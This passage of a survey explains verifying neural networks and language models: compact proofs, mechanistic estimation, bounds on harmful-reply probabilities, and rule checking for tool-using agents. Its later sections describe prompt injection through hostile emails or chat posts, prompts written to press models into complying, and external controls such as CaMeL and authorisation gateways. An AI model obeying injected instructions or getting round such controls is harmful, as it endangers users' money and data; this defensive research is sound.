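A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^14 such triples but only 2.5 billion pairs. Gross and colleagues therefore also looked for proofs that don't check every triple. For these, they found the worst case of each part of the network separately and added the results. As with interval arithmetic, the total can be too pessimistic, because the separate worst cases may never occur together.

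One of their tricks recovers much of the loss. Suppose one part of the network contributes y and another contributes z − y, where y is between 0 and 10 and z is between 0 and 1. The sum is z, so its true minimum is 0, but adding the parts' separate minimums, 0 and −10, gives −10. The second part's average over z is 0.5 − y. If we first move that average into the first part, the two parts become 0.5 and z − 0.5. Their minimums are 0.5 and −0.5, which add up to the correct 0.

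In all, Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 shorter ones. These are some of the results, averaged over the 151 networks:

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Separate worst cases, with the averaging trick | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Separate worst cases, without the trick | 2 million | 34.9% |
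| With the trick and a simplified direct influence | 2 million | 63.3% |
| The same simplification with a cruder error bound | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Shortening the proof further saves much less and lowers the guaranteed accuracy much more. Gross and colleagues also used their method on 604 networks trained on lists of other lengths.

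A bound on accuracy is weaker than a proof that the network never makes a particular mistake. The cubic proof leaves about 790,000 lists unsettled, although the average network is wrong on only about 13,000. If one of the unsettled lists mattered more than the others, the 95.3% bound would not show whether the network handles it correctly. The bound also treats all lists as equally likely, though Gross and colleagues say that adapting it to other input distributions is straightforward.

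### Small errors that add up

The short proofs replace parts of the network with simpler versions. For example, the table that determines the attention from one number to another is almost entirely a single pattern, in which larger numbers receive more attention. This pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest. In one class of proofs, networks that fitted the pattern more closely tended to get higher bounds.

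But a proof has to account for what the simpler version leaves out. The attention table is the product of four smaller tables of weights. If the program multiplies them and then simplifies the result, the error is small. Multiplying the tables takes time, so Gross and colleagues tried simplifying each one first and bounding the combined error. The bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the proved accuracy fell to almost nothing.

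For example, suppose a network adds up 1,000 errors, each either 0.01 or −0.01. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.3. But if nobody can explain why they should cancel, a proof has to allow for all of them having the same sign, which gives a total of 10, about 30 times the typical total. If this happened in each of four layers, the factors could multiply to about a million.

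Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. If so, understanding a deep network's main algorithm would not be enough to prove much about the network. They suggest replacing worst-case bounds with arguments about what typically happens.

### Other networks

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applies compact proofs to networks that combine two elements of a mathematical group. In one case, the elements are the 120 ways to reorder five objects, and the network must compute the result of one reordering followed by another. Researchers had published conflicting explanations of how these networks work. The paper turns each explanation into a proof, and its own explanation gives shorter proofs of tighter bounds than the earlier ones. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for judging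 explanations, since an explanation has to be both accurate and simple to give a good bound.

These tasks are small enough to check by brute force. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a related idea to image networks, using verifiers like those in the annual competition. Its algorithms look for a circuit, a small part of a network responsible for some behaviour, and prove that the circuit agrees with the whole network throughout a continuous region of inputs.

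Fully explaining even a tiny network is hard. *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters from the Alignment Research Center, which funded Gross and colleagues' work. Several are recurrent networks that read a list one number at a time and find the position of the second-largest. The smallest one analysed has ten parameters and reads two numbers. From its weights, the researchers worked out that it compares the numbers almost perfectly, with a mismatch of about one part in 2,000. It therefore fails only when the numbers are nearly equal, and they calculated that it fails on about one random pair in 13,000. Tests gave nearly the same rate.

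The largest network the researchers believe they more or less understand has 32 parameters. Another has 432 parameters, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. They worked out what 5 of its 16 neurons do, but most of the others were too densely connected to understand. They could not turn this partial understanding into a good estimate of the network's accuracy.

### Estimates in place of proofs

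The Alignment Research Center now aims for estimates instead of proofs. Its *Competing with sampling* gives an example. Suppose an AI model causes a catastrophe only if three conditions hold at once, and each holds with probability one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10^-18. Confirming this by running the whole model on random inputs would take about 10^18 runs, but about three million runs are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately.

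The estimate holds only if the conditions are independent. If they always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, which is a trillion times higher than the estimate. An estimate can therefore dangerously understate the probability, an error that a sound proof rules out.

The researchers call an estimate mechanistic if it comes from the network's structure and never assumes that untested inputs behave like tested ones. They conjecture that a mechanistic estimate can always be at least as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computing, if it is given suitable advice about the network's structure. They call this the matching sampling principle. They hope that on trained networks, which have a lot of structure, such methods will do much better than sampling.

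So far, their clearest results are for networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of such a network without running it on any input. (MLPs are plain layered networks like those in ACAS Xu.) They use the distribution of the inputs to calculate a summary of the values in the first layer, then use that summary to calculate one for the second layer, and so on.

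The summaries have to include how pairs of values vary together, as the small network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) shows. If x has a standard normal distribution, each ReLU's output has an average of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34. Adding the averages gives the correct average for y, 0.80. Adding the variances gives 0.68, but the true variance of y is only 0.36, because one ReLU is always zero when the other is positive. For more accuracy, Wu and colleagues also track relationships among three or four values.

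In networks with 256 neurons per layer, their best methods were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling when there were two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times when there were four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. They also used their method to estimate the probability of rare outputs. For outputs with a probability of about one in 570,000, the typical error was under 30%, using about as much computing as 5,695 sample runs. That many runs would usually produce no such output.

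These efficiency figures count arithmetic operations, but *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the researchers' unoptimised programs often take longer to run than sampling. The accuracy guarantee is also an average over randomly drawn weights, so it does not bound the error for any one network. Training can create relationships among many values at once, which the current summaries leave out. The researchers plan to watch a network during training and update the advice at each step. One of them writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that the eventual aim is to estimate the probability that a model causes a catastrophe, then train the model until that estimate is acceptably low. The author adds that the group does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning a network's structure into advice.

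Hilton, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, present methods that compete with sampling on several purely mathematical problems, including estimating how many truth assignments satisfy a random 3-SAT formula. The group had conjectured that mechanistic estimates could always beat sampling by at least a logarithmic factor. In December 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that this is true for several problems but false in general. An internal OpenAI model found the counterexample. The matching sampling principle, which requires mechanistic estimates only to match sampling, is still a conjecture.

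### What an algorithm can decide about any transformer

Compact proofs rely on people understanding a particular network. One could instead look for an algorithm that answers a question about any transformer automatically. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study a basic question of this kind: given a transformer that accepts or rejects its input, is there any input it accepts?

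Many safety questions contain this basic one, so if it is too hard to answer, they are too. For example, a transformer might be required to accept a file only if every key in it has a permitted value. Verifying this means showing that the transformer accepts no file that breaks the rule.

The answer depends on the length of the inputs and the precision of the numbers:

| Inputs | Numbers | Can an algorithm always decide? |
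|---|---|---|
| any length | exact | no |
| any length | bits grow with the logarithm of the input's length | no |
| up to n tokens | exact or rounded | yes, but NP-complete or harder |
| any length | fixed number of bits | yes, but NEXPTIME-hard |

The two negative results concern transformers that attend only to the highest-scoring positions and have detailed enough information about position. Sälzer and colleagues show that such a transformer can check whether its input describes a solution to a certain kind of tiling puzzle. No algorithm can determine for every such puzzle whether a solution exists, so none can determine for every such transformer whether it accepts any input.

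A limit on length makes the question decidable, because an algorithm can try every input. The problem's complexity depends on how the limit n is written. If n is written as n marks, the problem is NP-complete, like the ReLU problem that Katz and colleagues studied. If n is written in binary, the problem is NEXPTIME-complete. A limit of one million then takes only 20 bits to write, but the algorithm may still have to consider inputs a million tokens long. NEXPTIME-hard problems provably have no algorithm that always runs in time polynomial in the size of the question.

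Fixed precision has a similar effect to a length limit. With a fixed number of bits, a transformer can distinguish only finitely many positions, so its information about position eventually repeats. Sälzer and colleagues show that this makes the question decidable for inputs of any length. If the position information follows a regular cycle, as is common in practice, the problem can be solved in nondeterministic exponential time (NEXPTIME).

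*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves that the same question is EXPSPACE-complete for fixed-precision transformers in which each position attends to exactly one other. Any algorithm for it therefore needs an exponential amount of memory in the worst case. Checking whether two such transformers accept exactly the same inputs is equally hard. One reason is that a small transformer can count so high that the length of the shortest input it accepts can grow like 2^(2^n) with the transformer's size n. For n = 10, this expression is about 10^308.

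Language models in use have a fixed precision and a maximum prompt length, so in principle an algorithm can decide any such question about one run of the network. These results also describe the worst case over all transformers of a given kind. They rule out fast or fully general methods that are automatic, sound and complete, but not methods that sometimes fail to give an answer. The cubic proof is such a method. It is sound for every network with the right design, but it gives a useful bound only if the network works roughly as its developers think.

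## Language models: bounding the probability of every possible reply

There are too many possible prompts to check a language model on all of them. One can instead fix a single prompt and try to cover every reply the model could give.

A language model writes a reply one token at a time. Each forward pass gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, including a token that ends the reply. A program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

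The formula that turns the model's scores into probabilities never gives exactly zero, so nearly every string has some chance of appearing. If each token of a 20-token string has a probability of at least one in a million, the whole string has a probability of at least 10^-120. It is then false to say that the model never writes this string, although nobody will ever see it happen. But a harmful reply can take millions of forms, and their probabilities add up, so the useful quantity is the total probability of all bad replies.

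### How BEAVER searches the replies

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, present a program that computes a lower and an upper bound on the probability that the reply to a given prompt is acceptable. (They published new experiments in a revised version in November 2026.) The program needs an automatic test that labels each finished reply acceptable or not. It builds a tree of replies, starting from the empty one:

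1. Pick the most probable reply in the tree that is still open.
2. If it is unfinished, run one forward pass on it and add a branch for each possible next token.
3. If it is finished, apply the test and close it.
4. Repeat until every open reply has a probability no higher than a chosen tolerance, or until a budget of forward passes runs out.

The lower bound is the total probability of the finished replies that passed the test. The upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of those that failed.

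Suppose the first token can be A, B or C, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. After A, the reply ends acceptably with probability 0.9. After B, it ends in a violation with probability 0.8.

| Forward pass | Run on | Newly settled | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty reply | nothing | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | A | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 acceptable | 0.54 | 1 |
| 3 | B | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 in violation | 0.54 | 0.76 |

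The gap of 0.22 is the total probability of the replies that are still open: 0.06 for those that begin with A, 0.06 for B, and 0.10 for C. Every possible reply is either closed or continues exactly one of the open ones, so the true probability must lie between the two bounds even if the search stops here. The next forward pass would be on C.

Expanding the most probable unfinished reply first reaches a given tolerance with the fewest expansions. A continuation is never more probable than its own beginning, so any method must expand every unfinished reply whose probability exceeds the tolerance, and this rule expands no others. The probabilities of all partial replies of one length add up to at most 1, so with a tolerance of 0.001, fewer than 1,000 partial replies of each length can exceed it.

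A modern language model's vocabulary has around 150,000 tokens, and storing a branch for each would be slow. BEAVER therefore keeps at most the 500 most likely tokens at each step and treats the rest as permanently open. This widens the gap between the upper and lower bounds, but both remain sound.

The program can also save work when no continuation of a partial reply can pass the test. If the test forbids the command "rm" anywhere in a reply, every continuation of "rm" fails, so the program can reject the whole branch at once. In a small example by Wadhwa and colleagues, this saves three of eight forward passes and lowers the upper bound from 0.91 to 0.83.

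### Results for five models

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, all with downloadable weights and none newer than 2025. BEAVER needs the probabilities of the next tokens, so outsiders cannot use it on a model they can reach only through a company's online service. There were three tasks:

- **Privacy.** The prompt gives five people's email addresses and asks for a sixth person's. A reply fails if it contains any of 3,294 addresses from the emails of the bankrupt company Enron, which are public. Replies have at most 16 tokens.
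- **Secure code.** The model continues a C or C++ program that stops just before an insecure line. A reply fails if the code matches one of 64 patterns of insecure programming. Replies have at most 32 tokens.
- **Toxicity.** The model completes a sentence whose beginning tends to provoke toxic text. A reply fails if a classifier called Detoxify scores it, or any beginning of it, at 0.5 or higher. Replies again have at most 32 tokens.

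The team drew 300 prompts per task at random from several thousand combinations of a request and instructions that pressed the model to comply. They set the tolerance to 0.01 for privacy, with at most 500 forward passes per prompt, and to 0.001 for the other tasks, with at most 2,500 passes.

A prompt counted as "risky" if the upper bound on the probability of an acceptable reply was below 0.9, which proves that the model fails more than 10% of the time. It counted as "safe" if the lower bound was at least 0.9, so a "safe" prompt can still produce a violation in up to one reply in ten. All other prompts remained undecided.

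| Model | Privacy: risky / safe / open | Secure code: risky / safe / open | Toxicity: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

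A model's result on one task was a poor predictor of its results on the others. Qwen3-4B had the fewest risky prompts on toxicity, but on secure code it did little better than Gemma-3-12B, which was risky on almost every toxicity prompt.

The team compared BEAVER with a second sound method, which draws whole replies at random and adds the exact probability of each new one to the passing or failing total. This method must generate a full reply for every draw, and a repeated reply adds nothing to either total.

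| Task | BEAVER's forward passes per prompt | Time per prompt | Prompts left open | Compared with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 19 | 3.5 s | 6% | about the same risky prompts, 13 times fewer passes |
| Secure code | 1,139 | 133 s | 46% | 1.2 times as many risky prompts, 1.5 times fewer passes |
| Toxicity | 538 | 123 s | 21% | 7.6 times as many risky prompts, 4.4 times fewer passes |

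The times are for 32 prompts running at once, so all 300 prompts of a task took less than 25 minutes on one graphics processor, or on two processors for the largest model. On the toxicity task, the classifier took 73% of the time.

Because the 300 prompts are a random sample, the results also give a lower bound on the share of risky prompts in the whole collection. For Qwen3-4B, 54 of 300 toxicity prompts were risky, so with 95% confidence at least 14% of all the toxicity prompts are risky for it. The corresponding bound is 26% for Qwen3-30B-A3B and between 83% and 90% for the other three models. For every model, the bound is at least 42% on privacy and at least 27% on secure code. These bounds are cautious because open prompts count as not risky. The prompts were written to cause failures, so the results don't show how often the models fail in ordinary use.

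### What certainty adds to sampling

The sampling method in this comparison is stricter than ordinary statistics because it counts only exact probabilities. On toxicity, at least 68% of Gemma-3-12B's probability falls on failing replies, averaged over the prompts. If the true rate of toxic replies to a prompt were 10% or less, the chance of drawing five toxic replies in a row would be at most one in 100,000. Drawing five replies takes at most 160 forward passes, while BEAVER used 595 on average for this model, some of them after the prompt already counted as risky. Ordinary sampling can therefore find most such prompts quickly and with near certainty, though without the proof that BEAVER provides.

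Proof would be more valuable for very rare failures, which sampling tends to miss. But BEAVER's gap is usually too wide for these. For Qwen3-4B it averages 0.22 on toxicity and 0.25 on secure code, so the program cannot show that a typical prompt leads to a violation less than 1% of the time. On these tasks, the tokens it drops at each step account for about 2% of the probability by themselves.

Lowering the tolerance helps only a little for the extra computation. For Qwen3-4B on the toxicity prompts, lowering it from 0.01 to 0.0001 took about 50 times as many forward passes, but closed only a third of the gap and reduced the number of open prompts from 118 to 95.

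Long replies widen the gap further. Suppose the most likely next token always has a probability of 0.9. The most likely 32-token reply then has a probability of about 0.03, but no text longer than 65 tokens has a probability above 0.001. With a tolerance of 0.001, the search would stop before it finished any 500-token reply.

A long reply is easier to prove bad than good, because a toxic beginning makes the whole reply toxic, while a harmless beginning can still be followed by toxic text. Wadhwa and colleagues ran into this problem with two reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The chains were too long to cover, so the team sampled 50 for each of ten toxicity prompts and ran BEAVER on the answer that followed. Of one model's 500 chains, 301 contained a decision to refuse, but BEAVER could prove the answer safe after only one of those 301. A refusal can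 be phrased in many ways, and each phrasing was too improbable for the search to reach.

### Settings, tests and prompts

The bounds also depend on how a program chooses tokens. The main experiments used the model's own probabilities, but deployed systems often favour likely tokens and exclude unlikely ones. With one such setting for Qwen3-4B, the number of open secure-code prompts fell from 144 to 9 because far fewer replies were possible. If the program always chooses the most likely token, only one reply is possible and no prompt stays open. Developers can verify whichever setting they deploy, but the result applies only to that setting.

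Even with the same settings, two runs put three to six of the 300 prompts in different categories. The computed probabilities vary slightly from run to run, so these proofs have the same weakness as those about image classifiers.

Each bound also depends on the automatic test. The toxicity test is a neural network classifier, and the guarantee does not cover its mistakes. When the team raised the classifier's threshold from 0.4 to 0.8 in an earlier experiment with 318 prompts, the number of risky prompts for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 243 to 201. The privacy test cannot distinguish an address the model memorised from one it guessed from the pattern of the five examples. All the tests treat a reply as finished at the length limit, so a reply that would turn toxic at the 33rd token counts as acceptable.

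Finally, a bound covers one exact prompt, and small changes in wording can greatly change the probability of a harmful reply. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to trick the model under test. Some rewordings changed the estimated probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request, the estimate for the model Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19%.

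### Proofs and estimates for rare harmful replies

A probability of one in a million sounds negligible, but at 2.5 billion messages a day, a figure reported for ChatGPT, it would mean 2,500 bad replies daily. Angell and colleagues show how easily a short test misses such replies. They gave five models 313 harmful requests and compared the single reply made of the likeliest tokens with 10,000 random replies to the same request:

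| Model | Requests with a harmful likeliest reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Even 10,000 harmless replies leave room for a rate of about 0.03%, by the 3/n bound.

One response is to prove a lower bound on the probability of harm. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) build a tree of partial replies, as BEAVER does, but search first where the network's internal activations suggest that harm is likely. The bound is the sum of the exact probabilities of the harmful beginnings they find. If the activations are misleading, the search finds fewer of these, but the bound still holds.

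With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the proved lower bounds on the probability of a harmful reply to a single prompt ranged from zero to about 1.3 in a million. Random sampling with the same budget found no harmful replies, which gave upper limits between 4% and 28% at 95% confidence. The true probability for a prompt could lie anywhere between its lower bound and its upper limit. A positive lower bound proves that a harmful reply is possible, and the search produces examples that developers can use in further training. But only an upper bound could show that a model is safe enough, and the proof does not provide a useful one.

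Wadhwa and colleagues wrote their own version of this method and ran it on two models, with 50 prompts per task. It certified 12 and 13 secure-code prompts as risky on the two models, while BEAVER certified 19 and 18. On toxicity, it certified 6 and 20 prompts, while BEAVER certified 8 and 47. However, this comparison used the 10% threshold, and Nazeri and colleagues designed their search for much rarer harms.

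Other researchers estimate the probability instead of proving a bound on it. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, which draws replies from an altered version of the model that produces harmful replies more often, then corrects for the alteration. Suppose a harmful reply has a probability of 0.0001 in the original model, so 500 draws would probably not produce it. If its probability in the altered model is 0.1, 500 draws produce it about 50 times. Each appearance counts as 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001 of a reply, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001/500 = 0.0001.

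These estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They are correct on average, but a single run can give an estimate that is far too low if the altered model seldom produces some kind of harm that the original produces. Angell and colleagues also used their estimates for 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst case among the remaining 70%, with good results. The split was random, so rewordings of the same request could fall into both groups, which makes prediction easier than it would be for new kinds of request.

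*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model. The model generates many replies in parallel, pausing at intervals so that the partial replies can be grouped by how likely they seem to turn harmful. Small groups that seem likely to turn harmful get extra copies of their replies, which share the group's total weight, while large groups lose some of their replies. For example, if a partial reply with a weight of 0.01 becomes ten copies, each copy has a weight of 0.001. The estimated probability of a harmful reply is the total weight of the harmful replies at the end.

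Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on three kinds of harmful request to Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples per run:

| Kind of request | Rate in 10,000 ordinary samples | Error of Angell and colleagues' method | Error of Liu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.6% | 31% | 14% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.8% | 44% | 16% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 129% | 26% |

The reference rate for illegal goods is based on only about 25 harmful replies, so it is itself uncertain. This problem is worse in the test on a small story-writing model, where toxic stories have a probability of about one in 80,000. The best version of the new method came within 1% of the reference on average, but that reference is based on about 13 toxic stories in a million samples, so such close agreement is partly luck. Estimates from single runs also varied by more than the probability itself.

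Their samples can be reused if the definition of harm becomes broader. Researchers can apply the new test to the same replies and still get an estimate that is correct on average, whereas replies from an altered model may leave out the newly forbidden kinds.

All these estimates concern random replies to a given prompt. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) instead studies random inputs to a model that always picks its most likely token. It aims to estimate the probability, between about 10^-5 and 10^-9, that an input leads to a particular harmful output.

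### A model with few possible inputs

For a narrow enough task, a verifier can cover both the inputs and the replies. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026) examines a small transformer that plans how to manufacture a part. The transformer reads six features of the part and writes a sequence of operations, such as milling and grinding, from a vocabulary of 53 tokens. Only 7,840 parts are possible.

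The method builds a Markov chain for each part, with partial plans as its states. It follows every token with a probability of at least 0.5% and counts the rest as unresolved, which gives the same kind of interval as BEAVER. A model checker then calculates the probability that a complete plan obeys the required order of shaping the part, cutting it and then finishing its surface.

The developers of the transformer had released several versions, trained on different shares of the data. The versions trained on 15%, 30% and 50% all wrote the correct plan for every test part when they took the likeliest token each time. But random draws from the same models were not equally reliable:

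| Share of data used in training | Correct likeliest plans | Test parts with at least 90% of probability proved well ordered |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 100% | 58% |
| 30% | 100% | 97% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% |

The low figure for the first model comes from unresolved probability, not from plans known to be in the wrong order. Each part took less than a second, so checking all 7,840 would be easy. The method works well here because a trained model of this kind puts nearly all its probability on one short plan.

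### Constrained decoding

A developer can also change which replies are possible. In constrained decoding, before the model chooses each token, a separate program checks which tokens could still lead to a reply of the required form. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. If a reply must consist of the word "refund" and a whole number from 0 to 100, the model can write "refund 40" but never "refund 4000" or an apology.

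In this case "never" is true for every prompt and any network weights. As with a shield, the proof is about a small program instead of the network. The program has to look ahead so that it never allows a token that makes a valid ending impossible. The length limit must also leave enough room for the reply to finish.

Removing tokens to enforce an output format changes the probabilities of the remaining replies. Suppose a model answers a dangerous question with a refusal 98% of the time, with "yes" 1.5% of the time and with "no" 0.5% of the time. If the format allows only "yes" and "no", the probability of "yes" rises to 75%. A bound on the unconstrained model therefore doesn't apply to the constrained one, and a verifier has to run again with the constraint in place.

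A reply can also have the right form and still be wrong. "Refund 100" has the right form even if the customer is owed 10, and a program can follow every rule of the C language and still contain a security hole. Spieker and colleagues measured this problem in a model that writes molecules in SMILES, which represents them as strings of characters. They gave it 200 short beginnings, and for 110 of them their search found no chemically valid molecule. For the other 90, about two-thirds of the probability of complete strings fell on molecules that break the rules of chemistry.

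A developer could add such chemical rules to the constraint, because a program can check them. Many other requirements are harder to reduce to a list of forbidden strings. For instance, if constrained decoding blocked all 3,294 email addresses in BEAVER's privacy test, every reply would pass, but the model could still reveal an address by writing "at" and "dot" instead of the symbols.

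## Tool-using agents: checking every action sequence the rules allow

An agent's language model cannot send money or delete a file by itself. It writes a request for a tool call, and an ordinary program carries it out. Developers can put rules in that program, such as "no payment without approval", and have it refuse every call that breaks them.

This lets engineers verify an agent without analysing its model. The verifier assumes the model may request any available call at any time, then searches every sequence of calls that the program would carry out. If no sequence violates the specification, the agent meets it whatever the model writes, even if a malicious email has misled the model or the developers have replaced it with a new version. The same reasoning lets engineers check a domain model for any planner and prove a shield safe for any policy.

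### Searching a payment agent by hand

Suppose an agent can read mail, ask its user to approve a payment, and pay. The program records whether the user has approved and whether the agent has paid. Its only rule is to refuse to pay until the user has approved. The specification is that the agent never pays without approval. The search starts in state 1:

| State | Approved | Paid | After "read mail" | After "ask" | After "pay" |
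|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | 1 | 2 if the user agrees, otherwise 1 | refused |
| 2 | yes | no | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | yes | yes | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The forbidden combination, paid but not approved, never appears. In 20 steps the model can make about 3.5 billion (3^20) sequences of requests, and all of them stay within these three states.

The proof is correct, but the agent can still do serious damage. Suppose the user approves a payment of 10 and the model then requests a payment of 10,000. The program finds an approval on record and pays. Neither the rule nor the specification refers to the amount. The last row also shows that the agent can pay any number of times on one approval.

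The developer can fix both problems by recording how much approved money is left. Call this amount r, and let it start at 0. When the user approves an amount, the program adds it to r. The program makes a payment only if it is at most r, and then subtracts it from r. After every step,

total paid = total approved − r

Since r is never negative, the agent never pays more than the user has approved in total. This argument covers every possible amount and any number of steps without listing states, much as a barrier certificate does.

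The new rule still allows the agent to pay the wrong person, so the program should record the payee too. The proof also assumes that every payment goes through the program and that the user sees the same figure the program records.

### Authorisation rules at Amazon

Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, sells a service of this kind called Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore. Its gateway sits between the agent and its tools and blocks every call that no rule permits. In *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, two AWS researchers argue that developers should treat the language model as an untrusted actor and put the controls outside it. The service became generally available on March 3, 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

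Customers write the rules in Cedar, an open-source language for authorisation (deciding who may do what). One example rule permits a bulk discount if the buyer has platinum status and orders at least 50 items, unless the order includes limited-edition or seasonal products. The buyer's status comes from a login token, which the model cannot alter, and the quantity comes from the model's request. The gateway checks both against the rule each time the agent requests a discount.

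Cedar has no loops and stores nothing between decisions. This makes it possible to translate a set of rules into a mathematical formula and prove facts about every possible request. AWS gives examples of what this analysis can find:

- **A rule that permits nothing.** It requires the customer to be both gold and platinum, because the author wrote "and" instead of "or".
- **A rule that permits everything.** It accepts any order of at least 100 items or fewer than 100 items.
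- **A conflict.** One rule permits refunds under $100 for gold customers, while another forbids refunds under $500 for the same customers. Prohibitions take priority, so the first rule has no effect.
- **The effect of a change.** The old rule blocks discounts on limited-edition products, and the new one blocks them only for orders above 200 items. The extra condition looks stricter, but the new rule permits more, such as a discount on 73 items.

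The analysis happens before the agent runs and covers all requests, but the gateway applies the rules to one request at a time, so a rule that permits refunds under $500 does not limit how many refunds the agent makes. To enforce "approval before payment", another program must record approvals and supply that record with each request. The guarantee covers only calls that go through the gateway.

### Separating trusted from untrusted data

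A rule about amounts cannot tell whether a payee's name came from the user or from a stranger's email. This matters because of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the agent reads. CaMeL, which researchers led by Google DeepMind published in 2025, addresses the problem by tracking where each value came from. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

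1. A "privileged" language model reads the user's request, but no untrusted text. It writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the plan and makes the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs a fact from an email or document, a "quarantined" language model extracts it. This model has no access to tools, and the interpreter stores its answer as an ordinary value.
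4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks these labels against the security rules.

Suppose the user asks the agent to send Bob a message, and Bob's address is in a chat channel. The agent's plan is to read the channel, extract the address and send the message. A hostile post in the channel might change the extracted address, but it can't add a step to the plan, whatever the quarantined model writes. To keep the message from going to the wrong address, the system needs a rule, for example that the recipient's address must come from a trusted source.

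According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all the prompt injections in AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks such as banking and booking travel, while completing a comparable share of the tasks. This is a test result, not a proof, and Nikolaou and colleagues note that CaMeL's developers listed its lack of formal treatment as a limitation.

### Checking a whole plan before it runs

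CaMeL checks each call just before making it, so it may refuse a call after the agent has already done most of the task. Such checks also cannot enforce a liveness property such as "the agent eventually closes every incident ticket it opens". The check has no reason to refuse the call that opens a ticket, and if the agent never closes the ticket, there is no later call to refuse.

CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, relies on having the whole plan before the first tool call. It translates the plan into a transition system, labels each step with the tool it uses and the sources of its inputs, and checks it with the model checker nuXmv. The translation ignores the conditions on branches and loops, so the transition system can take either branch and repeat a loop any number of times. This over-approximates the plan's real behaviour and can cause false alarms. If nuXmv finds a violation, the privileged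 model receives the counterexample and rewrites the plan.

The check covers every run of one plan, whatever the emails contain and whatever the quarantined model extracts from them. It does not cover other plans, so CaMeLoT has to check each new plan that the privileged model writes. The payment agent's proof covers every sequence of requests, so it does not have to be repeated.

Nikolaou and colleagues tested CaMeLoT on an agent that responds to security alerts. They wrote seven rules, such as getting approval before disconnecting a computer, and an unsafe plan for each rule. CaMeLoT rejected all seven plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL rejected only one. The team chose rules that CaMeL cannot naturally express, so this result shows which rules CaMeLoT can handle, but not how often real plans break them. CaMeLoT could also reproduce 22 of 28 CaMeL policies for AgentDojo. The other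 six depend at least partly on facts known only as the plan runs, such as who can read a shared file.

Some developers fix an agent's workflow in advance as a graph of steps, which a tool can check once before deployment. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes one such tool, AgentProof. In a study of 18 workflows, it found structural defects in 27% and violations of a rule requiring human approval in 55%. AgentProof checks graphs with up to 5,000 nodes in less than a second. But most agents choose their steps as they go, and the survey found no study that had model-checked realistic plans with hundreds of actions.

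### Rules and guard programs

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) works entirely while the agent is running. It defines a small language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, a money transfer triggers one rule, and if the recipient is not a family member, the program asks the user to confirm. Other responses are to stop the agent, take a different action, or have a language model review the situation.

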